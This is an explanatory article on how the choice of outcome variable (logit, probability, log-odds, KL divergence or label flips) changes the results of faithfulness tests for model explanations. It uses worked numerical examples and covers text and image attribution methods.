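# Choosing the outcome variable when testing whether an explanation is faithful

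## What is the outcome variable in a faithfulness test?

A faithfulness test checks an explanation of a model's behaviour against the model itself. The tester changes something the explanation marks as important, such as a word in the input, runs the model again and compares the two responses. The outcome variable, or outcome for short, is the quantity the tester takes from each response to compare them. It can be the score of the original answer, its probability, or just which answer scored highest.

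An explanation is faithful to the extent that it is accurate about what the model does. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness in nearly these words, for one input at a time. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

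In real data, too, an explanation can match human judgment better while picking out words that affect the network less. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They compared attention weights, which control how a network mixes information from different words, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered copies of the input. On the film reviews, attention weights matched the human markings better, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a measure of agreement that runs up to 1. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the network's probability for its own answer by 0.187 on average, compared with only 0.129 for attention's top words.

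Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every faithfulness test is a proxy. Sun (2026) makes this point about all the common forms of explanation in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. The outcome variable provides the scale for measuring that degree.

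### The explanations under test

Researchers run these tests on four kinds of explanation. An input attribution gives each input feature, such as a word or pixel, an importance score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as a list of numbers that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. To test an input attribution, researchers remove or replace the high-scoring features.

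A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections proposed to carry out a particular behaviour. The usual test is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one saved from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The tester saves activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserts them one component at a time into the Colosseum run, and measures how the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" change.

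An internal feature is a direction or learned unit in the activations that researchers take to represent a concept. They test it by steering, which means strengthening or weakening the feature while the model runs and observing how the output changes.

Written reasons are the explanations a language model writes, either after its answer or as a chain of thought before it. A reason given after the answer was never part of the input, so the tester cannot test it by deleting it and rerunning the model. Sun describes a common test in which the tester inserts a word into the question instead. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention the inserted word.

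### Four choices in one removal test

Take a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive, neutral or negative, and give it "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". It answers "positive" with probability 0.844. An attribution method ranks "superb" as the most important word. The tester deletes the word, and the probability of "positive" falls to 0.491. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic below follows from them.)

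Even this small test involves four decisions, including what to change and what to measure. The tester could have replaced "superb" with a blank token or a different adjective, and chose to measure the probability of the original answer.

Then comes the scoring of the change. Subtraction gives a fall of 0.353. Division by the starting value gives a fall of 42 per cent. Patching studies often use a fraction of a different kind: Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, take a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt, and a run on the corrupted prompt with one clean activation restored, and compute

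(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means that it restored the clean result.

The last decision is how to average over inputs, which can change the result substantially. Suppose a quantity starts at 4.0 on one sentence and falls by 1.0, and starts at 0.1 on another and falls by 0.2. Averaging the two fractional falls, 25 and 200 per cent, gives about 113 per cent, while dividing the total fall by the total starting value gives 29 per cent. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, pools an error measure the second way so that near-zero denominators cannot inflate it.

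### The outcomes, computed on one example

The classifier's last layer gives each class k an unnormalised score, its logit z(k). For the full sentence the logits are 3.0 for positive, 1.0 for neutral and 0.0 for negative. Without "superb" they are 2.0, 1.0 and 1.6. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all classes j.

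This gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 for the full sentence, and 0.491, 0.180 and 0.329 after the deletion. In the table, c is the original answer "positive", r is a rival class, and p′ is the probability after the deletion.

| Outcome | Formula | Full sentence | Without "superb" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | z(c) | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Probability | p(c) | 0.844 | 0.491 | −0.353 |
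| Log-probability | ln p(c) | −0.170 | −0.712 | −0.542 |
| Log-odds | ln [p(c) / (1 − p(c))] | 1.687 | −0.037 | −1.724 |
| Logit difference, rival "negative" | z(c) − z(r) | 3.0 | 0.4 | −2.6 |
| Logit difference, rival "neutral" | z(c) − z(r) | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| KL divergence from the original | Σ p(k) ln [p(k) / p′(k)] | 0 | 0.319 | +0.319 |
| Label flip | does the class with the largest z(k) change? | positive | positive | no flip |

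A single logit has no fixed zero because, as *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) explains, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. If the deletion had also raised all three logits by 2, the logit of "positive" would have risen from 3.0 to 4.0, but its probability would still have fallen by 0.353. For this reason, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), a study of attribution inside language models, records the probability at each removal step instead of the raw logit used in the original protocol.

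The logit difference avoids the problem because any shared constant cancels. The softmax denominator cancels too, so the difference in logits equals the difference in log-probabilities, and its exponential is the ratio of the two probabilities. In a much-studied task, a language model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 on this task, so the model gives the right name about exp(3.5), or 33, times the probability of the wrong one. However, someone has to pick the rival answer, and the result depends on that choice. Deleting "superb" moves the logit difference by 2.6 if the rival is "negative" and by 1.0 if it is "neutral".

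With KL divergence, the tester doesn't have to choose a rival class, because it compares the whole distribution before and after the change. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, whether the change helped or hurt the original answer. A label flip records only whether the top-ranked class changed. In the example, "positive" drops below one half but stays on top because the other two classes share the rest, so there is no flip. Over many inputs, flips can be averaged into a rate, such as the percentage of sentences whose label changed. A finer version counts how many important words the tester must erase before the label changes.

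### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues gave the field its two standard scores for text attributions, and both use probability as the outcome. Write x for the input, R for the words that the explanation selects, and c for the class predicted on the full input:

comprehensiveness = p(c | x) − p(c | x without R)

sufficiency = p(c | x) − p(c | R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed those words, and low sufficiency is good because it means they were enough. In the example, with R = "superb", comprehensiveness is the 0.353 already computed. If the classifier, shown only "superb", returned logits of 2.4, 0.6 and 0.2, the probability of "positive" would be 0.784 and sufficiency would be 0.060.

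Either score can be negative. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports negative sufficiency on a clinical triage task, where a model was more confident when given only the top-ranked words than when given the whole case description. The study attributes this to filler and distracting sentences in the full text.

Attributions give every word a score, so the tester also has to decide how many words count as selected. DeYoung and colleagues either used a fixed number, matched to the average length of the human markings in each dataset, or averaged the results over several cut-offs (the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words). The averaged version is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. They also scored random word orderings as a baseline, which got 0.058 for comprehensiveness on the film reviews, compared with 0.129 for attention.

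Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the same outcome, the probability drop, under two different interventions. They can still rank explanations differently. On the same film reviews, simple gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but lost to it on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097, where lower is better). The rankings differ because the tester removed different parts of the input, so the difference is not evidence about whether to use probabilities or logits.

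### Outcomes read from generated text

A language model is a classifier over its vocabulary. At each step it gives a logit to every token (a word or piece of a word), so all the outcomes above apply to the next token. For longer answers, one option is to keep the original answer and measure the probability the model assigns to it after the intervention. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the tokens of a three-token answer had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer would have probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02.

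The other option is to have the model generate new text. Nguyen treats this as a different question from re-scoring the original, and it does behave differently, because once one token changes, every later token depends on the new one. The new text is not a number, so the tester has to derive a variable from it, such as whether the final answer is the same, whether a certain word or concept occurs, or what grade a judge gives it.

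Tests of written reasons can use either sort of outcome. In the inserted-word test that Sun describes, the original version records whether the answer changed, and later versions measure the shift in the probabilities of the possible answers. For explanations of a model's uncertainty, Sun measures the change in entropy, which is how spread out the answer distribution is. Sometimes the tester has no choice, because some commercial models return text but no probabilities.

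### The explained output need not be the measured outcome

Most attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to some quantity, called the explained output. Sarpong and Commey use the logit of the target class, but DeYoung and colleagues' scores then measure a probability. So the quantity explained can easily differ from the quantity measured. *Every Component Is a Lookup* states that it explains the target token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, and that it measures the probability.

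The choice of output to explain matters because it changes the explanation. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the same generated tokens on 120 factual questions, explaining each token's logit, log-probability and probability in turn. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input feature along a path from a blank input to the real one. The resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens had correlations of 0.57 (logit and log-probability), 0.62 (logit and probability) and 0.47 (log-probability and probability), where 1 would mean identical rankings. The last correlation is the lowest, even though log-probability and probability always put output tokens in the same order.

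*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains a model to produce attributions, varies the output being explained but keeps the test fixed. It uses two measures of circuit quality to compare three training targets: logit difference, cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the right answer) and a smoothed form of accuracy. Logit difference generally did best. The method's default evaluation also uses logit difference, so some of that advantage may come from the match between training and test.

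Such a match can give a method an advantage. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) discusses Value Zeroing, which scores a feature by zeroing it and recording the effect on the prediction. In theory, no method should beat it on a deletion test that measures probability change, since the test repeats what the method did. According to the paper, this guarantee may weaken when deletion tests are scored by prediction flips, as its own are.

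### Outcome swaps

The cleanest way to test whether the choice of outcome matters is an outcome swap, which keeps the explanations, interventions and inputs fixed and computes a second outcome from the same model runs. This takes almost no extra computation, because the probability, the KL divergence and the label can all be computed from the logits. If attribution method A beats method B on probability drop but loses on label flips, the change of outcome must be responsible. The two outcomes must be compared by the rankings they produce or the sets of components they select, because a fall of 1.0 in a logit and a fall of 0.353 in a probability have no common unit.

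*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* scores five word-attribution methods on 100 inputs, using both probability and log-odds as the outcome variable. On a task of judging how two sentences relate, S1-SHAP had the highest comprehensiveness on both outcomes. It scored 0.664 in probability and 4.927 in log-odds, where LIME was second with 4.803.

The same study also tried replacing the words with a mask token instead of deleting them. S1-SHAP's comprehensiveness fell from 0.664 to 0.598, and that of KernelSHAP, a closely related method, fell from 0.658 to 0.584. The outcome was probability in both cases, so the change in intervention caused the entire drop. For image attributions, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) similarly argues that the ranking of methods on deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on what replaces the removed features.

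Comparisons between published studies are weaker evidence because studies with different outcomes tend to differ in their interventions as well. Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of intervention can matter in patching. They corrupted prompts either by adding random noise to a key word's internal representation or by swapping in a similar word, then looked for the attention heads (small components that move information between words) behind the John-and-Mary task. They used probability as the outcome in both cases. With word swaps, they found one of the three "name mover" heads identified in earlier work and neither of the two "duplicate token" heads. With noise, they found none of the name movers and one of the duplicate token heads. If one paper had used noise with probabilities and another had used word swaps with logit differences, and the two disagreed about the circuit, a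 reader could not have told which choice caused the disagreement.

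## How can one experiment produce different winners under different outcomes?

Shanklin and colleagues call two faithfulness criteria rank-non-equivalent if they can put the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They vary the criterion while keeping the score, such as a probability or a logit, fixed. An outcome swap varies only the score and keeps the same criterion, under which the tester removes each method's top-ranked features and the method with the largest effect wins.

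### One input and two classes

Take a classifier with two classes, and write d for the logit difference z(c) − z(r) between the original answer c and its only rival r. The softmax formula then reduces to

p(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

which always rises with d. Every method starts from the same d, so the method that leaves the lowest d also leaves the lowest probability. If d starts at 2 and one method leaves 1.5 while another leaves 0.1, the second wins on logit difference (a drop of 1.9 against 0.5) and on probability (0.356 against 0.063). The same goes for log-probability and log-odds.

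Label flips cannot reverse this order, but they can hide it by producing ties. The label flips when d falls below zero, so if one method flips it, any method that leaves a lower d does too. In the example, neither method flips the label, so they tie. KL divergence gives the same order as long as every method lowers d. But it doesn't distinguish a rise in d from a fall, so a method that makes the model much more confident can score higher than one that makes it slightly less confident.

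This guarantee covers tests that rank explanations by the size of the drop. Shanklin and colleagues also describe tests of whether the attribution scores predict each drop, such as infidelity, which measures the average squared gap between predicted and observed changes. In these tests, the outcomes can give conflicting results even on one input. Suppose d is 8, and deleting either of two words lowers it by 3, while deleting both lowers it by 6. Scores of 3 and 3 predict every change in d exactly. But the probability falls by 0.006 when either word is deleted alone and by 0.119 when both are, so no two additive scores can predict all three drops in probability. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates the same problem in memory experiments, where two influences can add up in the strength of a memory but not in the probability of recalling it.

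### Three inputs and three winners

The guarantee can fail when there are several inputs. The table below shows invented results for three methods on three inputs, still with two classes. Each cell gives the logit difference, with the probability of the original answer in brackets.

| Input | Before removal | After A's removal | After B's removal | After C's removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (0.9997) | 3 (0.9526) | 7 (0.9991) | 7.9 (0.9996) |
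| 2 | 2 (0.8808) | 1.5 (0.8176) | 0.1 (0.5250) | 1.8 (0.8581) |
| 3 | 1 (0.7311) | 0.8 (0.6900) | 0.1 (0.5250) | −0.2 (0.4502) |

The mean drop in logit difference is (5 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3 = 1.90 for A, (1 + 1.9 + 0.9)/3 = 1.27 for B and (0.1 + 0.2 + 1.2)/3 = 0.50 for C. The other outcomes come from the same nine removals:

| Outcome, averaged over inputs | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in logit difference | 1.90 | 1.27 | 0.50 | A |
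| Probability drop | 0.050 | 0.187 | 0.101 | B |
| Drop in log-probability | 0.060 | 0.283 | 0.170 | B |
| KL divergence | 0.022 | 0.127 | 0.055 | B |
| Label flips | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | C |

Logit difference and probability rank the methods in the same order on each input: A, B, C on input 1; B, A, C on input 2; and C, B, A on input 3. They differ only in how much weight each input gets. A lowers the logit difference by 5.7 in total, with 5.0 of that on input 1, where the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9526. B's removals on inputs 2 and 3 change the logit difference by less than this but change the probability by far more. C changes both quantities very little on the first two inputs and wins on flips because it pushes the logit difference on input 3 just past zero.

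### Which inputs count most

The exchange rate between logits and probabilities follows from the derivative of the softmax function. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give it as

∂p(c)/∂z(i) = p(c) (δ − p(i))

where δ is 1 if i is the class c itself and 0 otherwise. For the answer's own logit the slope is therefore p(1 − p), and with two classes this is also the slope of the probability in d. For log-probability, dividing by p gives a slope of 1 − p. These slopes show how much a small fall in d counts at different starting points:

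| Outcome | Slope | d = 8 | d = 2 | d = 1 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.0003 | 0.105 | 0.197 | 0.250 |
| Log-probability | 1 − p | 0.0003 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 |

On the probability scale, a small fall in d counts nearly 600 times as much on input 3 as on input 1. Probability therefore gives most weight to inputs where the model's probability is near 50%, either before or after the removal. Logit difference gives every unit of d the same weight, so inputs where d can fall a long way can dominate the average. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

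The flat part of the curve near p = 1 is called saturation. Log-probability also saturates there, but not near p = 0, where its slope approaches 1. It therefore keeps falling even when probability has almost no room left to fall. As a result, an average drop in log-probability can depend heavily on a few inputs where the original answer became nearly impossible. Probability, however, cannot fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's patching experiments, the right answer started at a probability of 0.03 and so could lose at most 0.03, which makes components that suppress the answer hard to detect.

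Saturation is common in current language models. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and recorded the probability of each letter. Many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one letter, although Mistral's models were an exception. Among models trained to reason before answering, gpt-oss and Magistral also concentrated the probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread it more evenly.

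Qwen3 is nearly certain of the next token at many positions in a chain of thought. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. The entropy of the next-token distribution was below 0.01 at 50.64 per cent of positions and above 0.672 at only 20 per cent. Entropy below 0.01 means the top token has a probability of at least about 0.9987, so the slope p(1 − p) at those positions is at most about 0.0013, roughly 1/190 of its maximum. A probability-based test averaged over a whole chain of thought would therefore depend mostly on the minority of uncertain positions, unless the removals were strong enough to make the other positions uncertain too.

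### When averaging cannot change the winner

For some sets of results, all these outcomes must agree after averaging. Let u be any outcome that rises with d, such as probability or log-probability. A method's mean drop is the mean of u before removal minus the mean of u after it. The first mean is the same for every method, so the comparison depends only on the logit differences after removal.

Economists often want to know whether one gamble beats another for everyone who prefers more money to less, and the result they use also applies here. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) states it as a lemma about first-order stochastic dominance. One quantity has a mean at least as high as another's under every increasing function if and only if its cumulative distribution never lies above the other's. If the two distributions cross, neither quantity dominates, so which one has the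 higher mean depends on the function chosen.

For a faithfulness test on a fixed set of inputs, this amounts to a simple check. Sort the logit differences that each method leaves, from lowest to highest, and compare the lists position by position:

- A leaves 0.8, 1.5 and 3.
- B leaves 0.1, 0.1 and 7.
- C leaves −0.2, 1.8 and 7.9.

B is lower than A in the first two positions and higher in the third, so the two cross. A and C also cross, as do B and C. For each pair, some increasing outcome favours one method and another increasing outcome favours the other. A method that left 0.7, 1.4 and 2.9 would beat A on mean logit difference, probability and log-probability, and would at worst tie with it on flips. It would not have to beat A on every input, because the sorted values can come from different inputs.

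The check requires the same function u for every input. Fractional drops don't meet this requirement because each input's drop is divided by its own starting value, so the ranking of two methods can reverse even though their sorted lists don't cross.

A test on a single input can also involve averaging, as AOPC does over several cut-offs. Suppose the logit difference d for one input starts at 8, and the tester removes the 10 per cent of words that a method ranks highest, then the top 20 per cent. With method A's ranking, d falls to 3 and then 2.9. With method B's, it falls to 7.9 and then 0. A has the larger mean drop in logit difference (5.05 against 4.05), but B has the larger mean drop in probability (0.250 against 0.049).

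When there are two classes, averaging ranks instead of drops removes this source of disagreement between probability and logit difference. In the three-input example, the mean ranks are 2.00 for A, 1.67 for B and 2.33 for C, so B wins on either outcome. However, averaging ranks counts a narrow win on one input as much as a large win on another.

### More than two classes

With a third class, the outcomes can disagree on a single input and a single removal. The probability of the original answer depends on its lead over every rival:

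p(c) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−[z(c) − z(r)])), where the sum runs over all rivals r.

A logit difference measures only one of those leads. The film-review classifier in the previous section started with logits of 3.0 for positive, 1.0 for neutral and 0.0 for negative, and deleting "superb" changed them to 2.0, 1.0 and 1.6. Suppose a second attribution method ranks "acting" first, and deleting that word changes the original logits to 2.5, 2.0 and −1.0. The probability of "positive" falls by 0.353 without "superb" and by 0.233 without "acting", so the first method wins on probability. The second method wins if the tester instead measures the lead over "neutral", the runner-up on the full sentence, because that lead falls by 1.0 without "superb" and by 1.5 without "acting".

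With three classes, label flips can also disagree with probability drops. Listing the original answer first, one removal might leave the classes at 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, and another might leave them at 0.48, 0.50 and 0.02. The first removal causes the larger probability drop, but only the second changes the label. The label cannot flip while the original answer's probability is above one half. Below that, a flip depends on whether the remaining probability is concentrated on one rival or spread over many. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, an answer can lose most of its probability and still be the most likely.

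On a single input, probability, log-probability and log-odds rank methods in the same order for any number of classes, because each increases with p(c) and depends on nothing else.

### A shift common to all logits

A shift shared by all the logits can also decide which method wins, because it changes the raw logits but not the softmax probabilities. Suppose three classes start with logits of 5, 3 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the first class is the target. Removing what method A identifies as important lowers every logit by 3, to 2, 0 and −2, so the probabilities don't change. Removing what method B identifies as important leaves logits of 4, 3 and 1, so the target logit falls by only 1, but the target probability falls to 0.705. Method A wins on the raw logit, while method B wins on probability and on logit difference.

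Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show more generally that adding the same arbitrary function g(x) of the input to every logit leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". If a logit is read as an unnormalised log-density, a pixel-removal test that uses raw logits measures how much more or less typical of its class the altered image is under a generative model implicit in the classifier. This is different from measuring how the classifier tells classes apart, and they recommend scoring such tests by the change in probability or accuracy.

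Shifts of this kind may arise in ordinary networks too. Training with softmax does not constrain the common part of the logits, so it can vary and need not track anything in the image. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) nevertheless finds that this common part reflects contrast and sharpness, and that changing an image's brightness shifts the logits of a robustly trained network. Painting over pixels changes brightness and contrast, so a removal test could also produce a common shift. How often this changes the winner would have to be measured.

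Heimersheim and Nanda are less critical of raw logits in language models. They call the raw logit somewhat unprincipled but report that it tends to work in practice, and they suggest setting the mean of the logits to zero to reduce the problem. In the example, the target's centred logit is then 2 both before and after method A's removal, so the spurious drop disappears. Srinivas and Fleuret's objection doesn't apply to logit differences.

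### Thresholds

A flip rate counts only removals that move an input across the boundary between two labels. In the three-input example, A lowers d from 8 to 3 on input 1, which doesn't count because d stays positive. C lowers d by only 1.2 on input 3, but this counts as a flip because d falls to −0.2. If d had fallen to 0.1 instead, C's flip rate would have dropped from 1/3 to 0 and all three methods would have tied, while its mean drop in logit difference would have changed only from 0.50 to 0.40. With hundreds of inputs, each near miss matters less, but the inputs near the boundary still decide the result.

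Thresholds also distort the credit given to features that work together. Suppose d starts at 2.5 and each of three words contributes 1 to it. Deleting any one of them leaves d at 1.5, so the label doesn't flip and all three look irrelevant. If some other change has already reduced d to 0.5, deleting any one of them flips the label, and that word looks decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of both errors when researchers use accuracy or rank to search for important components. They consider such discrete measures better suited to confirming a finished hypothesis, where the tester wants to know whether the model still gets the answer right.

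### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant k preserves their order, so it cannot change the top-ranked answer or any flip rate. It multiplies every logit difference by k, which leaves the ranking of methods by mean logit difference unchanged too. But it can reorder the mean probability drops, because it moves inputs along the curve. These are the mean probability drops for the same three methods and inputs at four values of k:

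| k | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.067 | 0.030 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.056 | B |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.187 | 0.101 | B |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.179 | 0.294 | C |

When probability is the outcome, each method wins at some value of k. For small k, all the inputs lie near d = 0, where the curve is almost straight with a slope of 1/4. The mean probability drop is close to k/4 times the mean drop in logit difference, and A wins on both. For large k, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1. A removal then changes the probability substantially only if it flips the label or leaves the two classes almost tied, so the mean probability drop approaches the flip rate and C wins.

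Engineers routinely multiply logits by a constant k. This is called temperature scaling, and the temperature is 1/k. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes its two main uses, which are correcting classifiers whose probabilities are too extreme and adjusting how random a language model's text is. To correct a classifier, engineers choose the k that best fits its probabilities to a fresh set of labelled examples. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularized the method for overconfident networks, where the fitted k is below 1.

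Two teams could therefore test the same explanations on the same classifier, one before this correction and one after, and find different winners by probability drop. They would still agree on every flip and on the ranking by logit difference.

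## For image classifiers, does it matter whether logits or probabilities are used?

An attribution method for an image classifier can explain a class's logit or its probability, and a faithfulness test can measure either one. Two studies measured both for the same altered images. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) found that the best explanation depended on which one was measured, while *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) found that it hardly did. The choice of which one to explain mattered in both studies, for a reason that follows from the softmax gradient.

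### The gradient of a class probability

Many attribution methods for images start from a gradient, which is the rate at which an output changes as one pixel x changes. The previous section gave the slope of a class probability in each logit. Multiplying each slope by the rate at which that logit changes with x, and adding up, gives

∂p(c)/∂x = p(c) [(1 − p(c)) ∂z(c)/∂x − Σ p(r) ∂z(r)/∂x]

where c is the explained class and the sum runs over its rivals r. The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p(c), so dividing them by that amount gives weights that add up to 1. With α(r) = p(r) / (1 − p(c)), the gradient becomes

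∂p(c)/∂x = p(c)(1 − p(c)) [∂z(c)/∂x − Σ α(r) ∂z(r)/∂x]

Up to a scale factor, the gradient of a class's probability is the gradient of its logit minus a weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients. The most probable of those other classes gets the most weight.

Subtracting the rivals' weighted average gradient can change how the pixels rank. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for fulmar, 0.3 for albatross and 0.1 for gull, so the two rivals' weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A pixel on the bird's body raises all three logits at a rate of 2, because any seabird might have it. A pixel on the beak raises the fulmar logit at a rate of 1, lowers the albatross logit at the same rate and doesn't affect the gull logit. The body pixel therefore ranks first by logit gradient. But the subtraction gives 2 − 2 = 0 for the body and 1 − (−0.75) = 1.75 for the beak. Multiplying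 by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 gives probability gradients of 0 and 0.42, so the beak pixel ranks first by probability gradient.

The gradient of the class probability p(c) is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by p(c)(1 − p(c)). For log-probability, the factor is 1 − p(c). Both factors are positive and the same for every pixel of an image, so a method that takes its gradient at the image itself ranks pixels identically whether the output is probability, log-probability or log-odds.

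The factor varies along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, so the three outputs may not agree. This is why Nguyen could find different rankings for the log-probability and the probability of the same token.

### Contrastive attribution

Contrastive attributions subtract the evidence for rival classes. An early example is *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class's score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the ordinary method produced the same map for both classes, highlighting both animals. The contrastive version highlighted only the zebra when explaining "zebra".

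Explaining the probability achieves much the same thing without a new method. Grad-CAM, a widely used attribution method for images, makes a coarse heatmap by adding up the activation grids from a network's last convolutional layer, each weighted by the average gradient of the class's score. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that, before the usual last step of discarding negative values, the heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the class's logit heatmap and each rival class's. In one example photograph of a cat and a dog, the logit heatmap for "tiger cat" wrongly highlights the boxer dog, and the probability heatmap does not.

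Wang and Wang compared three ways of subtracting the rivals. Mean contrast gives every rival the same weight, max contrast subtracts only the strongest rival, and their own weighted contrast uses the weights α(r) above. They proved that weighted contrast is equivalent to explaining the probability when the explanation method is plain gradients, Grad-CAM or one of several related methods.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, reached a similar conclusion using HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM whose heatmap values add up to the class's logit. Adding the same pattern to every class's heatmap does not change the corresponding probabilities. It also does not change the differences between the classes' heatmaps, and these differences determine the probabilities exactly.

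### Lerma and Lucas's case for probabilities

Lerma and Lucas generally favour explaining probabilities, partly because classifiers are usually trained to minimise the cross-entropy, −ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability given to the image's correct class c. The gradient of this loss with respect to a pixel x is −(1/p(c)) ∂p(c)/∂x, so the gradient of that one probability captures the pixel's whole effect on the loss, whereas a researcher using logits would need the gradients of all of them.

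They also argue that two networks can have identical probabilities but very different logit gradients, because of the shared shift discussed in the previous section. They built such a pair in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* by adding the same term to every logit of VGG19, a standard image classifier. The term was ten times the total activation in the top-left position of the last pooling layer. The altered network gave the same probabilities as the original for every image. But its Grad-CAM heatmap for the "soccer ball" logit highlighted the top-left corner instead of the ball, and its heatmap for the "maze" logit highlighted the same corner. The heatmaps computed from probabilities did not change. They altered the network deliberately and showed the effect on a few images, so the result proves that logit explanations can fail in this way but doesn't show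 how often they do.

Lerma and Lucas make an exception for methods with vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which they suggest may do better with logits. When p(c) is close to 1, the scale factor p(c)(1 − p(c)) is close to 0, so the whole probability heatmap shrinks. Integrated Gradients is less affected because the path from a blank image to the real one usually includes points where the probability is still rising. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which attributes a language model's output to its components, explains logits partly because the softmax gradient vanishes when the model gives one token a probability close to 1.

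The exception may matter less for faithfulness tests than it seems to, because most of them use only the order of the pixels, which a factor common to the whole heatmap doesn't change. Rounding can still destroy this order, since 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1 once its logit leads by about 17. The shrinkage also matters when heatmaps are averaged over several images, because confident predictions then contribute almost nothing. Explaining the log-odds would avoid both problems if the software computes them directly from the logits, because their gradient still compares the class with its rivals and has no vanishing factor.

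Lerma and Lucas suggest log-probabilities as a third option. In preliminary tests, these gave almost the same Grad-CAM heatmaps as probabilities, as the formula predicts for a gradient at a single point. The heatmaps differed visibly for RSI Grad-CAM, which adds up gradients along a path.

### Moving images along their gradients

Wang and Wang tested four explanations on nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The explanations were the plain logit gradient and its mean, max and weighted contrasts. For each one, they moved every pixel very slightly in the direction that, according to the explanation, favours the target class, then recorded the target's logit, its probability and the network's accuracy. All three measurements come from the same altered images, so only the outcome variable differs between them.

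Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and got similar results. Moving images along the plain gradient or the mean contrast raised the logit, while moving them along the max or weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. They also corrected the published method, because the original equation contained errors and Wang and Wang confirmed that they had allowed changes three times as large as their paper stated.

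Mean contrast behaves like the plain gradient because it spreads the subtraction over the 999 other classes. The strongest competing class gets a weight of about 0.001, and the contributions of the others largely cancel.

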